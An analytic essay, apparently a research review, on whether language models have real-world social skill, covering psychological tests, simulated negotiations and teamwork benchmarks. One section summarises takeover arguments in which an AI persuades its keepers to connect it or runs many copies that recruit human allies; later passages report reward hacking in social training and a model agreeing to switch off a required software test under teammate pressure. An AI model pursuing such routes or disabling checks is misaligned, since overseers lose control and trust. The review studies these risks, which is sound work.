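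In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little research, so nobody counts them.

Kelly and colleagues have since found something close to what Moravec described. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects. But the researchers looked for questions that seemed simple to people and that some model had failed, which is the kind of selection Narayanan complains about. The pattern also concerns vision far more than dealing with other people.

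### People who adapt, deceive and bargain

A bargaining tactic can stop working once it is common. If every builder's lawyer used a model that opened 10% above its client's real demand, the company's lawyers would soon learn to take off 10%. Narayanan went further in his exchange with Cotra and doubted that "running a successful company" describes a fixed ability. Success depends on having an edge over rivals, and he asked what edge a model could give if every rival could use a copy of it.

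Cotra accepted that such abilities are relative, but concluded that a person without AI can't compete if everyone else runs their company with it. Chief executives might have to follow the AI's advice on every important decision because their competitors do, and would then be in charge in name only. Narayanan agreed that companies are heading towards heavy dependence on AI, and compared it with their dependence on the internet.

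AI has coped with opponents who adapt. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional players at poker, a game of hidden cards and bluffing. But unlike the builder's dispute, poker has a fixed set of legal moves, as chess does. An AI must also understand what kind of situation it is in. Narayanan used to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, and he won every time because he let it go first. When he asked one model why he was so good, it replied that he must be able to read robot minds. He told that story in April 2025 about models that are now obsolete, and extra training could plausibly fix the mistake.

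People's reactions can also make acting in society easier. Most of the people a lawyer deals with want to be understood, so they rephrase, add details and forgive a clumsy question. Someone taking an exam gets no such help. The way people adapt is therefore a reason to expect trouble mainly where interests conflict.

### Ability is not the same as standing

Even a model that negotiated brilliantly could not represent the builder in court. It has no licence to practise and no bank account in its own name, and she could not sue it for negligence. Society grants these things, along with a good deal of trust, to people and companies. Together they make up standing, which is separate from ability. A lawyer who moves abroad may lose the right to practise without becoming any worse at the job, and someone who inherits a company may have no idea how to run it.

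Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but think people can prevent those capabilities from turning into dangerous amounts of power. They say the superintelligence view is pessimistic about preventing this, so it relies on giving powerful systems the right goals.

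An agent may fail because it lacks standing rather than ability. If it cannot open an account because the bank requires a passport, the failure is not evidence about its social skill, since an expert negotiator without papers would fail too. To test ability alone, one can give the agent a human partner who signs whatever it asks and adds no judgement. Because a person can supply the missing authority in this way, lack of standing may be a weaker barrier than it looks. Companies and legal agents have always acted on authority that others give them, and Cotra's chief executive on paper would be giving an AI such authority on a large scale.

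Trust is harder to separate from ability, because people earn it partly by performing well. A lawyer's reputation for keeping promises comes from past conduct and makes the next negotiation easier. A new model has no such reputation, even if it would keep every promise. People may trust it more or less because of its developer's record.

### The case for an ordinary step

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about how people treat each other, including novels, quarrels on internet forums, court records and advice columns. A model can better predict what an angry tenant writes next if it represents what she wants and what she thinks the landlord is hiding. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) recounts how OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made this argument in 2023, saying that a network that learns to predict text well is learning about people's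 hopes and motives. On this view, models began learning about people before anyone tried to teach them law.

Such records show a model what others did and how it turned out, but not what would have happened if the model had acted differently, for example by making a different offer in a negotiation. Mitchell adds that people actively seek information and care about the consequences of what they do, while a model in training predicts text that others have written.

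A single general ability might carry over from exams to social tasks, as Simon's account of ill-structured problems would suggest. Newman points out that until recently people did much better than machines on the bar exam, and that scores on many benchmarks have gone from very low to very high in a short time. He suspects that running a company is a different kind of challenge, but concedes that nobody really knows. He also sees no reason to think that people are close to the best possible performance at anything.

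The required level of competence may also be modest. Many adults negotiate badly, forget appointments and misread their colleagues, but still hold jobs and keep friends. A model has to reach that level to act in society at all.

### Who expects what

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they expect useful applications and their adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly and much of the learning has to happen inside them. They have kept this view as models have improved. Their *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and why it won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

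Cotra thinks the step could come suddenly, because AI companies might focus on using AI to speed up their own research and put little effort into products such as a good personal assistant, which would be much easier to build once that research had sped up. People outside these companies would then have seen few weaker versions to prepare them. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies began trusting their systems to lead teams and handle large sums of money. He also said it would be a big shift if, by 2026, a general personal assistant could send emails and book flights and worked well out of the box.

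Mitchell's doubts suggest something closer to a difference in kind. She argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but often doesn't in models, which she and others call "jagged" intelligence. Jobs also require people to see how tasks fit together and to adapt as things change, so success on separate tasks can overstate how well a model would do a job. Kelly and colleagues' results give her some support. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, and most sets with any failure had just one failed question. But the best models now have few such failures, and a model with jagged abilities can still be highly capable overall. A client might accept an adviser with odd blind spots if she knew where they were, but locating them remains difficult.

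### Why the answer matters for claims about AI gaining power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could let an AI system take control. A system confined to one computer might persuade its keepers to connect it to the outside world, and later win over organisations or governments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could take control without being cleverer than people. Whoever trained the first system with human-level skills could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might earn money, recruit human allies and coordinate with one another.

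Both arguments depend on AI being able to work through people, although Bostrom's system could also use hacking or new technology. If social competence comes long after technical skill, persuasion is a less likely early route to power than breaking into computers. If the two come at about the same time, a system that can do valuable research may also be able to find accomplices.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in some persuasion experiments, researchers ask participants to give up nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Even if their prediction is right, much of Karnofsky's scenario would still be possible, because someone who takes a well-paid job from an anonymous employer may be acting entirely in their own interest.

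Compounding errors are also less of an obstacle when many copies of an AI can try. A plan with 100 delicate steps usually fails, but a fraudster needs only one victim. If each of 500 independent attempts has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people who notice one can warn others.

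## How do models do on written and simulated tests of social skill?

Psychologists have used written tests of social skill for decades, and the easiest way to find out whether a model has any is to give it those tests. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In a harder item, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options include canceling the meeting to have a coffee with him and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss.

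### Emotional intelligence and situational judgement

Both items come from emotional intelligence tests, which measure how well people understand and manage emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, ten times each. The models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, while people averaged 56%.

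| What the test taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Names the emotion that a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Names two mixed emotions from a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Picks helpful thoughts after a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| Picks a response to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

The human figures come from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly with students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%, still far below the models' scores. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because the models' lead was largest, at 30 points each, on the two tests whose full item lists are not public.

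A more serious doubt is about the answer keys, which come from experts or psychological theories. In the last test, a theory of conflict management determines when one should accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid. Each style is correct in four of the 20 items, so a model that always chose to accommodate would score only 20%, and a model that scores 75% must be distinguishing between situations to some extent. But a model trained on the textbooks behind the theory has an advantage over a student who hasn't read them, much as it did on the bar exam.

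Situational judgement tests are similar, but they focus on difficult moments at work. Employers use them because people's scores help to predict their job performance. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a test with 12 teamwork situations. Its unpublished answer key is based on ratings by 109 experts. Test takers pick the best and worst of four actions in each situation, and total scores run from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations above the average of 14.2 for 276 people applying to become pilots, a group that does well on such tests. Two of the other chatbots also beat the applicants, and two were level with them.

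In one of the 12 situations, however, none of the five chatbots picked the best action in any of their ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution that recognising a good action doesn't show that a model would behave competently.

### Knowing what someone believes, and using it

Theory-of-mind tests measure a more basic skill than choosing a tactful response. In the classic false-belief item, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test taker must say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A test taker who doesn't separate Sally's belief from the marble's actual location will say the box. Most children can make this distinction by about age five.

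In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind, but others soon showed that small changes to the stories could produce different results. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a later comparison of models with 1,907 people, which also covered irony, hints and faux pas (remarks that offend without the speaker realising it). GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas.

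Suppose the builder's lawyer has obtained the finance director's email, and the company's lawyers think it is still secret. The builder's lawyer has to recognise their mistake without being asked what they believe, and also has to predict that they will keep making low offers and decide when to show them the email.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that recognise what a person believes can also use that to predict and judge the person's actions. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Mary can't see through the can, so the correct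 answers are that she isn't aware of the mould, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

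Scores far below 50% mean that a model keeps making the same mistake, in this case judging Mary as if she knew what the first sentence of the story tells the reader. GPT-4o did this even when it reasoned step by step. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o concluded that her neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, though the neighbour could see only the toolbox.

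Much of the problem was that the models didn't use what they already knew. When Gu and colleagues included the first question and the model's own answer to it in the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on judgement. A model that needs reminding that the other side hasn't seen an email is still a poor negotiator, but developers can easily build such reminders into the software around it.

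These models are now old. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three small open models and found the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88% and 39% for the same model, so the exact figures depend on how researchers run the test. The gap also depends on the stories. On another theory-of-mind benchmark, each model's two scores, for recognising attitudes and for reasoning from beliefs, were within nine points of each other. These results don't show whether the largest models of 2026 still predict behaviour wrongly when they recognise what a character knows. A broader written test gives some idea of how well they infer what people think.

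### A broader test of 2026 models

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test meant to cover all of social intelligence and locate a model's weaknesses within it. The test has four categories, drawn from theories of human social skill and the judgement of 23 experts: norms, interaction, cognition and experience (learning from what happens). These divide into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower abilities, called facets. Each of the 137 questions targets one facet. The test taker reads a situation and ranks three responses from best to worst. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would score about 17%.

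Five leading models from the first half of 2026 averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 Chinese speakers with at least an undergraduate education. On social understanding, the dimension closest to theory of mind, models and people both averaged about 81%, but the models varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 92% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67%. The models' clearest leads were on social responsibility (90% against 73%) and using emotional information (96% against 83%).

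People clearly outscored the models only on communication, by 52% to 43%. This was the hardest dimension for both groups, and the two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did worst on it. In a question about meeting somebody for the first time, 71% of people ranked bowing at 180 degrees as the worst response. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness.

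The evidence for this weakness is limited. Communication has 12 questions across six facets, so the largest gap, 52 points on conversations with several turns, rests on very few questions. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of those questions right and Qwen3.6-plus got none right. The questions also use a Chinese setting, where judgements of politeness may differ from those elsewhere. Even the questions about long conversations have prepared answers, so the models never had to hold a long conversation themselves.

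### SOTOPIA, a simulated conversation with private goals

A model can give the right answer in writing and still fail to act on it, even in a very simple game. In one such game, two friends would rather go to a concert together than separately, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go every week, the fair solution is to take turns. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but didn't follow it when it played.

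*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to test how models act in richer situations. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a job, a personality and a secret. Each run puts two suitable characters, played by models or people, in a scenario and gives each a private goal. The characters' relationship determines what they know about each other. Friends see everything but the secret, and strangers see nothing. On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave, and a run lasts at most 20 turns. A judge, usually another model, then gives each player seven scores.

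In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Suppose that they are strangers and that the buyer's secret is that she resells furniture at a profit. She offers $70 and points out a scratch. He mentions that he is moving house on Friday, and they settle on $85. A judge might score the buyer like this:

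| Score | Range | Buyer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 6 | She paid $5 more than she wanted |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | She talked as her character would |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 3 | She learned that he is moving |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | She didn't mention reselling |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1 | They parted on good terms |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | She didn't lie or insult him |
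| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | 1 | She saved $15 on the asking price |

Her overall score is the average of the seven, about 2.9 out of a possible 5.7. No price satisfies both players, so her goal score depends partly on how well he bargains. A poor partner can also make a cooperative task fail. In one run, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common, and failed because Llama 2's replies repeatedly didn't address GPT-4's questions.

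GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested. Zhou and colleagues took the 20 tasks that were hardest for it and had people play them against GPT-4 or each other without knowing which. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 for goal completion against people. People averaged 5.95 against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other. The gap is probably smaller across all the tasks, since these 20 were the hardest for GPT-4. The transcripts suggest why it fell short. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened at $454, so the price could only go up. People opened at about $400. When two players had to choose music, GPT-4 soon proposed that each pick a few songs, whereas people tended to hold out for what they wanted.

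Training can correct at least some of this. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to plan a strategy before each reply, and it beat GPT-4o by 7.32% on goal completion. Either this kind of social skill is fairly easy to learn, or the score is easy to exploit. The researchers raise the second possibility, asking whether agents trained this way learn to reason about people or merely find phrases that succeed.

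Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *One Model, All Roles*, when they trained a model by having it play every part in a conversation. Among the practical difficulties, they list "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Every model scored near zero for secrets and for financial benefit, so those two scores didn't distinguish the models. Their trained model did become better at finding compromises and expressing empathy, as judged by GPT-5. The builder may not want a lawyer who is better at finding compromises, since GPT-4's trouble in the original study was that it compromised too soon.

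### Social Arena, where people vote

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training human judges for *Social Arena*, rather than using a model as judge. Their benchmark has 5,702 scenarios, which a model wrote from templates covering different relationships, interests and levels of formality. In one, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's start-up has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff, and Jamie has just said that he was answering emails at two in the morning. Two anonymous models each write Alex's next reply, along with his thoughts about what Jamie feels, wants and believes. At least three people compare the results and explain their preference. The 17,676 votes are used to rank the models by Elo, a chess rating system that rewards players more for beating strong opponents.

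GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the top three of 15 models, with similar ratings. The order changed with the type of scenario, so a model that handles romance well may handle conflict less well. The judges' comments are more informative than the ranking. Most were negative, and six of their ten most common themes concerned what the character did rather than how well the model understood the situation. Judges complained particularly that models failed to calm conflicts or bring matters to a conclusion. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' social intelligence is limited by how they act rather than by how well they understand situations.

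This agrees with the SimpleToM results, and *DialToM* (2026) notes that a second benchmark, RecToM, also found models that tracked people's mental states but failed to act on them. Counting complaints is an indirect measure of weakness, though, because judges may have more to say about a clumsy reply than about a clumsy thought. Social Arena also has no human contestants, so its ranking can show that GPT-5.1 writes better replies than a smaller model, but not whether either model writes better replies than a tactful adult.

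### The page, the judge and the partner

Most of these tests give the model information that people in the situation would have to find out for themselves. SimpleToM's stories mention the mould, and NICE provides a good response for the model to recognise. Even in Social Arena, where models write their own replies, they are told in the café scenario that Alex's success has made Jamie re-examine his own situation and that Jamie isn't jealous. Someone in Alex's position would have to infer that from a shrug and a remark about emails. He would also have to respond to whatever Jamie said next, whereas the model writes only one turn.

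Using a model as the judge adds another source of error, whose size depends on what is being judged. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4's scores for models correlated at 0.71 with human scores on goal completion, but at only 0.22 on keeping secrets. Deciding whether a remark gave away too much takes more interpretation than checking whether somebody bought a chair for $80. When GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 tended to be more generous.

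Social Arena's comparisons are mostly of the second kind. On 152 of them, human experts agreed on one of four verdicts: the first reply was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. Another human judge matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models matched it 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Wang, Chong and colleagues had a related problem in SOTOPIA, where their judge could give different scores to nearly identical conversations. A developer who trains a model against such a judge may teach it the judge's preferences.

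The third difficulty is the simulated user, a model that plays a person. Developers train models to be helpful, so a simulated client is likely to answer the question, volunteer the relevant facts and stay polite. The real builder might forget the phone call, change her mind or stop replying for a week.

SOTOPIA measures this difference on a small scale, with people and GPT-4 playing the same roles in the same 20 tasks. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. Before answering, GPT-4 usually restated what the other player had said, while people just answered. A model that practises with partners like GPT-4 therefore gets almost three times as much text per turn as it would from people, and more confirmation that the other side has understood.

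The same experiment gives less support to the idea that simulated people are easier to beat. People scored slightly lower on reaching their goals against GPT-4 than against each other (5.95 versus 6.15), when an easier opponent should have raised their scores. With 40 conversations of one kind and 20 of the other, a difference that small could be chance. People were also somewhat ruder to GPT-4 than to each other, averaging −0.60 rather than −0.10 on social rules, although nobody had told them who their partner was. A partner's manner seems to change how people behave, which a simulation with two models can't capture. These results are for a model from 2023, and newer ones may imitate people better if asked to be brief or evasive.

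### What a high written score adds to an exam pass

A firm can't tell from a bar exam pass whether a model has everyday social knowledge, but the written tests provide much of the missing evidence. In these tests, models can usually identify what a disappointed colleague feels and which of four responses would make matters worse, often more reliably than the people in the comparison groups. In Miller's pyramid of clinical competence, this is evidence that a model "knows how". SOTOPIA comes closer to "shows how", which clinical exams test by having actors play patients. In SOTOPIA, a model takes the actor's role.

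People who recognise a tactful response on a written test are somewhat more likely to give one themselves. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether models with better written scores also behave better in conversation. They used four techniques that raise theory-of-mind scores, such as instructing the model to take the other person's perspective, on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations where a user wanted help with mathematics, code or a document. GPT-4o became significantly better at emotional support, but when 100 people compared the versions in conversation, the gains were often too small to notice.

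The result is a warning to developers who train for the test, because the score can rise while users gain little. It is weaker evidence about how models differ, because a new model that scores far higher than GPT-4o on theory of mind has usually improved in many other ways too, and any of those could make it better with people.

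## Is social skill separate from general capability in models?

Developers make models more capable in general by giving them more computing power, more text and more practice on problems that a program can mark. If social skill improves along with general capability, these methods should eventually produce a model that can handle the builder's dispute. If social skill is separate, models could keep getting better at law without getting any better at negotiating. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for a century.

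### Social intelligence in people

In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into three kinds: mechanical intelligence for things, abstract intelligence for ideas and symbols, and social intelligence, which he defined as the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory might make a poor foreman because he lacked social intelligence. Thorndike expected someone who was outstanding in one respect to be above average in most others, but also expected a person's ability to vary more between the three kinds than within any one of them.

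Thorndike could print sample tests of abstract intelligence in his article, but he admitted that social tests were hard to devise. One idea was to show a child photographs of several women and ask which one was worried. He doubted that pictures could replace real people, because showing social intelligence requires others to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of one's own face and voice.

Later psychologists mostly used written tests to measure social intelligence, and Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, describe the results as ambiguous. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, for example, asked people to solve a social problem, name the emotion behind a remark and pick the best ending for a joke. Its scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence but did not agree with other measures of social intelligence. In 1978 Keating gave people three written social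 tests and three academic ones. The social tests correlated no more strongly with each other than with the academic tests. They were also no better than the academic tests at predicting how well people got on socially, as judged by their peers.

Social skill looked more separate when researchers watched people behave. In a 1984 study by Frederiksen and colleagues, participants played a doctor interviewing a patient, and their performance correlated weakly with their academic intelligence. A few of the correlations were negative. An earlier study of behaviour in interviews also found a distinct social ability. But Weis and Süß note that neither study showed convincingly that people who did well in one social setting did well in others. These findings suggest that written tests will tend to exaggerate how much social skill overlaps with general ability in models.

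### Inferring a common factor from correlated scores

Suppose researchers give many models tests of law, coding and negotiation. Law correlates with coding at 0.72 and with negotiation at 0.63, and coding correlates with negotiation at 0.56. A single hidden factor could produce all three figures. If its correlations with law, coding and negotiation are a, b and c, the three pairs of tests should correlate at ab, ac and bc. Then a² = (ab × ac) / bc = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so a is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for b and 0.7 for c.

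The factor therefore accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in negotiation scores. The other 51% could be real negotiating skill or measurement error, and three tests aren't enough to tell which. So the researchers add a test of comforting an upset colleague, which also correlates with the factor at 0.7. If the two social tests have nothing in common beyond this factor, they should correlate at 0.49. A correlation of 0.75 would mean that they share something that the law and coding tests don't, as we would expect if there were a separate social ability.

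*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to groups. In it, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, planning a shopping trip and dividing scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variance in one study and 44% in another. A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and at 0.26 with their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

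In the first study, the main factor explained 43% of the variance, although the five tasks correlated at only 0.28 on average. If every pair of tasks correlated at exactly 0.28, the main factor would explain (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 of the variance, or 42%, and five unrelated tasks would still give 20%. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and disputed that they supported a single general factor. Credé thinks that several things, including leadership and communication, affect a team separately, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). The original team defended its conclusion, but a later meta-analysis of 1,356 groups, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), favours a three-part structure of memory, attention and reasoning.

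The finding about reading emotions doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, but the effect is modest. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variance between groups. The finding gives some support to Thorndike's point about the foreman, since putting clever people together doesn't reliably produce a team that performs well.

### Why nearly everything correlates in models

Such analysis is harder for models than for people because models differ in size, and people have no comparable variable. A larger model, trained on more text, usually does better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests need quite different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factors earlier researchers found in models are largely proxies for model size. One of those earlier studies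 covered 591 models and found a factor that explained 66% of the variance in their scores.

Kearns analysed models' scores on 19 short reasoning and language tasks. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.64. Two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at 0.11. After he adjusted for each model's size, the average fell to 0.48.

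A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns's method, which includes model size and uses a scale that doesn't squeeze differences near 0% or 100%, gave two large factors, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. The change of scale seems to explain most of the difference, because a version that used the new scale but left out size found almost the same factors. Whether models appear to have one general ability or several can therefore depend on how a researcher expresses the scores. None of the 19 tasks involved dealing with another person, so the study doesn't measure social skill.

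### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure teamwork separately from ability at the task. It uses 240 tasks built from sources such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and recorded negotiations. The tested model joins a team of two to five, in which one teammate follows a script and causes trouble. After each message, other models judge whether the tested model complied, objected or hedged, and that judgment determines the scripted teammate's next line. The method resembles a clinical exam with actors. At the end, a program checks the outcome, for example whether a line of cheating code is still in place.

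Each model first attempts every task alone, with all the facts. It then works with a scripted teammate that behaves well, and then three times with one that causes the problem. In one group of tasks, the model inherits a weaker model's bad work instead. Only the tasks a model solved alone count towards its score, so being unable to write the code doesn't count as poor teamwork.

All 19 models' scores fell once trouble started, by 20.2 to 46.6 points out of 100. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost the fewest points and had the highest score at default settings, 76.6. The table gives average scores for five "frontier" models, the flagships of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

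| Dimension | What goes wrong | Frontier | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100 | 78 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact matters | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping on track | A senior teammate fixes on a minor problem | 83 | 53 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left cheating or false records | 81 | 45 |
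| Taking initiative | The team needs something that is nobody's job | 73 | 16 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 | 25 |

Every frontier model passed at least 93% of the tests on unsafe pressure and misconduct. Wu and colleagues expected this, because companies train these models heavily for safety. The results were weaker in bigger teams. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to approve switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. Three of the other frontier models never agreed.

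When a colleague withdrew or a job had no owner, models usually showed no sign of noticing. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave is due to place an £18,640 order. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but dealt only with its own orders. In another task, about a surgery list, Opus spotted a colleague's mistake and Astra missed it. Both models could do both tasks when working alone.

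In conflicts and under unsafe pressure, most failures came after the model had recognised the problem, which fits the complaints of Social Arena's judges. The results on emotional intelligence don't fit those complaints, because there the models mostly failed to notice the problem. But models can notice a problem without mentioning it, so Wu and colleagues may have counted too many failures to notice.

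#### Is giving in a failure?

In one conflict task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asks what each side needs and proposes the best possible split, worth 39 points to the two sides combined. The other group's leader wants a split worth 37 and threatens to walk away, and Opus accepts the lower split. Frontier models found the best split every time when they worked alone, and 84% of the time with a reasonable teammate. With a pushy one, they met all the conditions for success in only 14% of runs, although they asked about the other side's needs in 99%.

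A model scores 1 for full success, 0.5 for holding firm without full success, and 0 for giving in. It can therefore score higher by refusing to move than by reaching a nearly perfect deal. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest conflict score, 53, although it was second from last overall. It reached a valid agreement in only 71% of runs, compared with 99% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 19.

Wu and colleagues also scored the tasks by the total value of the deal, counting no deal as zero, and Sol got 95% of the possible points and Nemotron 67%. Conceding two points out of 39 to avoid a walkout looks sensible, so the 14% is a poor measure of how badly models handle conflict. But the total doesn't measure how the value is divided, so a negotiator could score well by giving the other side nearly everything it wanted, which wouldn't help the builder. Opponents also learn to threaten a model that predictably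 yields, an effect that a single negotiation doesn't show.

#### How closely does teamwork follow general capability?

Social skill closely tracks general capability across the whole range of models. For the 17 models with both figures, the teamwork score had a 0.92 correlation with a public index of general capability that covers coding, scientific reasoning, knowledge and work as an agent, and the index accounts for 85% of the variance in the score. A single component also explained 71% of the variance in the eight dimensions, and only conflict correlated negatively with it. Scoring conflict by the value of the deal changed its correlation with capability from −0.34 to 0.52 but barely affected the overall correlation.

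The high figure is more surprising because the benchmark leaves out tasks that a model can't do alone. A stronger model must therefore be getting something else right in a team, such as asking for a missing fact or checking work it takes over from others.

Among the strongest models, however, the index predicted teamwork poorly. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were less than a point apart on the index, at 52.6 and 53.4, but 11 points apart on teamwork. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score but came fourth for teamwork. Across the top six models on the index, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Six models are too few to show that more capable ones are worse teammates, but the 0.92 correlation clearly comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Exam scores are also poor predictors when comparing people who have all passed.

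No person took any of these tests, so we don't know whether a 45% pass rate on emotional intelligence is far below what human professionals would score or quite close to it. The teammates were all scripts or models, and real colleagues differ more than a script does. To check the judges, people labelled 40 messages and agreed with them on 33.

### SocialGym

Most social tests, including SOTOPIA, need a person or a model to judge what happened. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) instead uses 22 games whose rules determine the result. They include bargaining, bluffing with dice, and Werewolves, in which villagers try to find the secret killers among them. Ten models played every role against each other.

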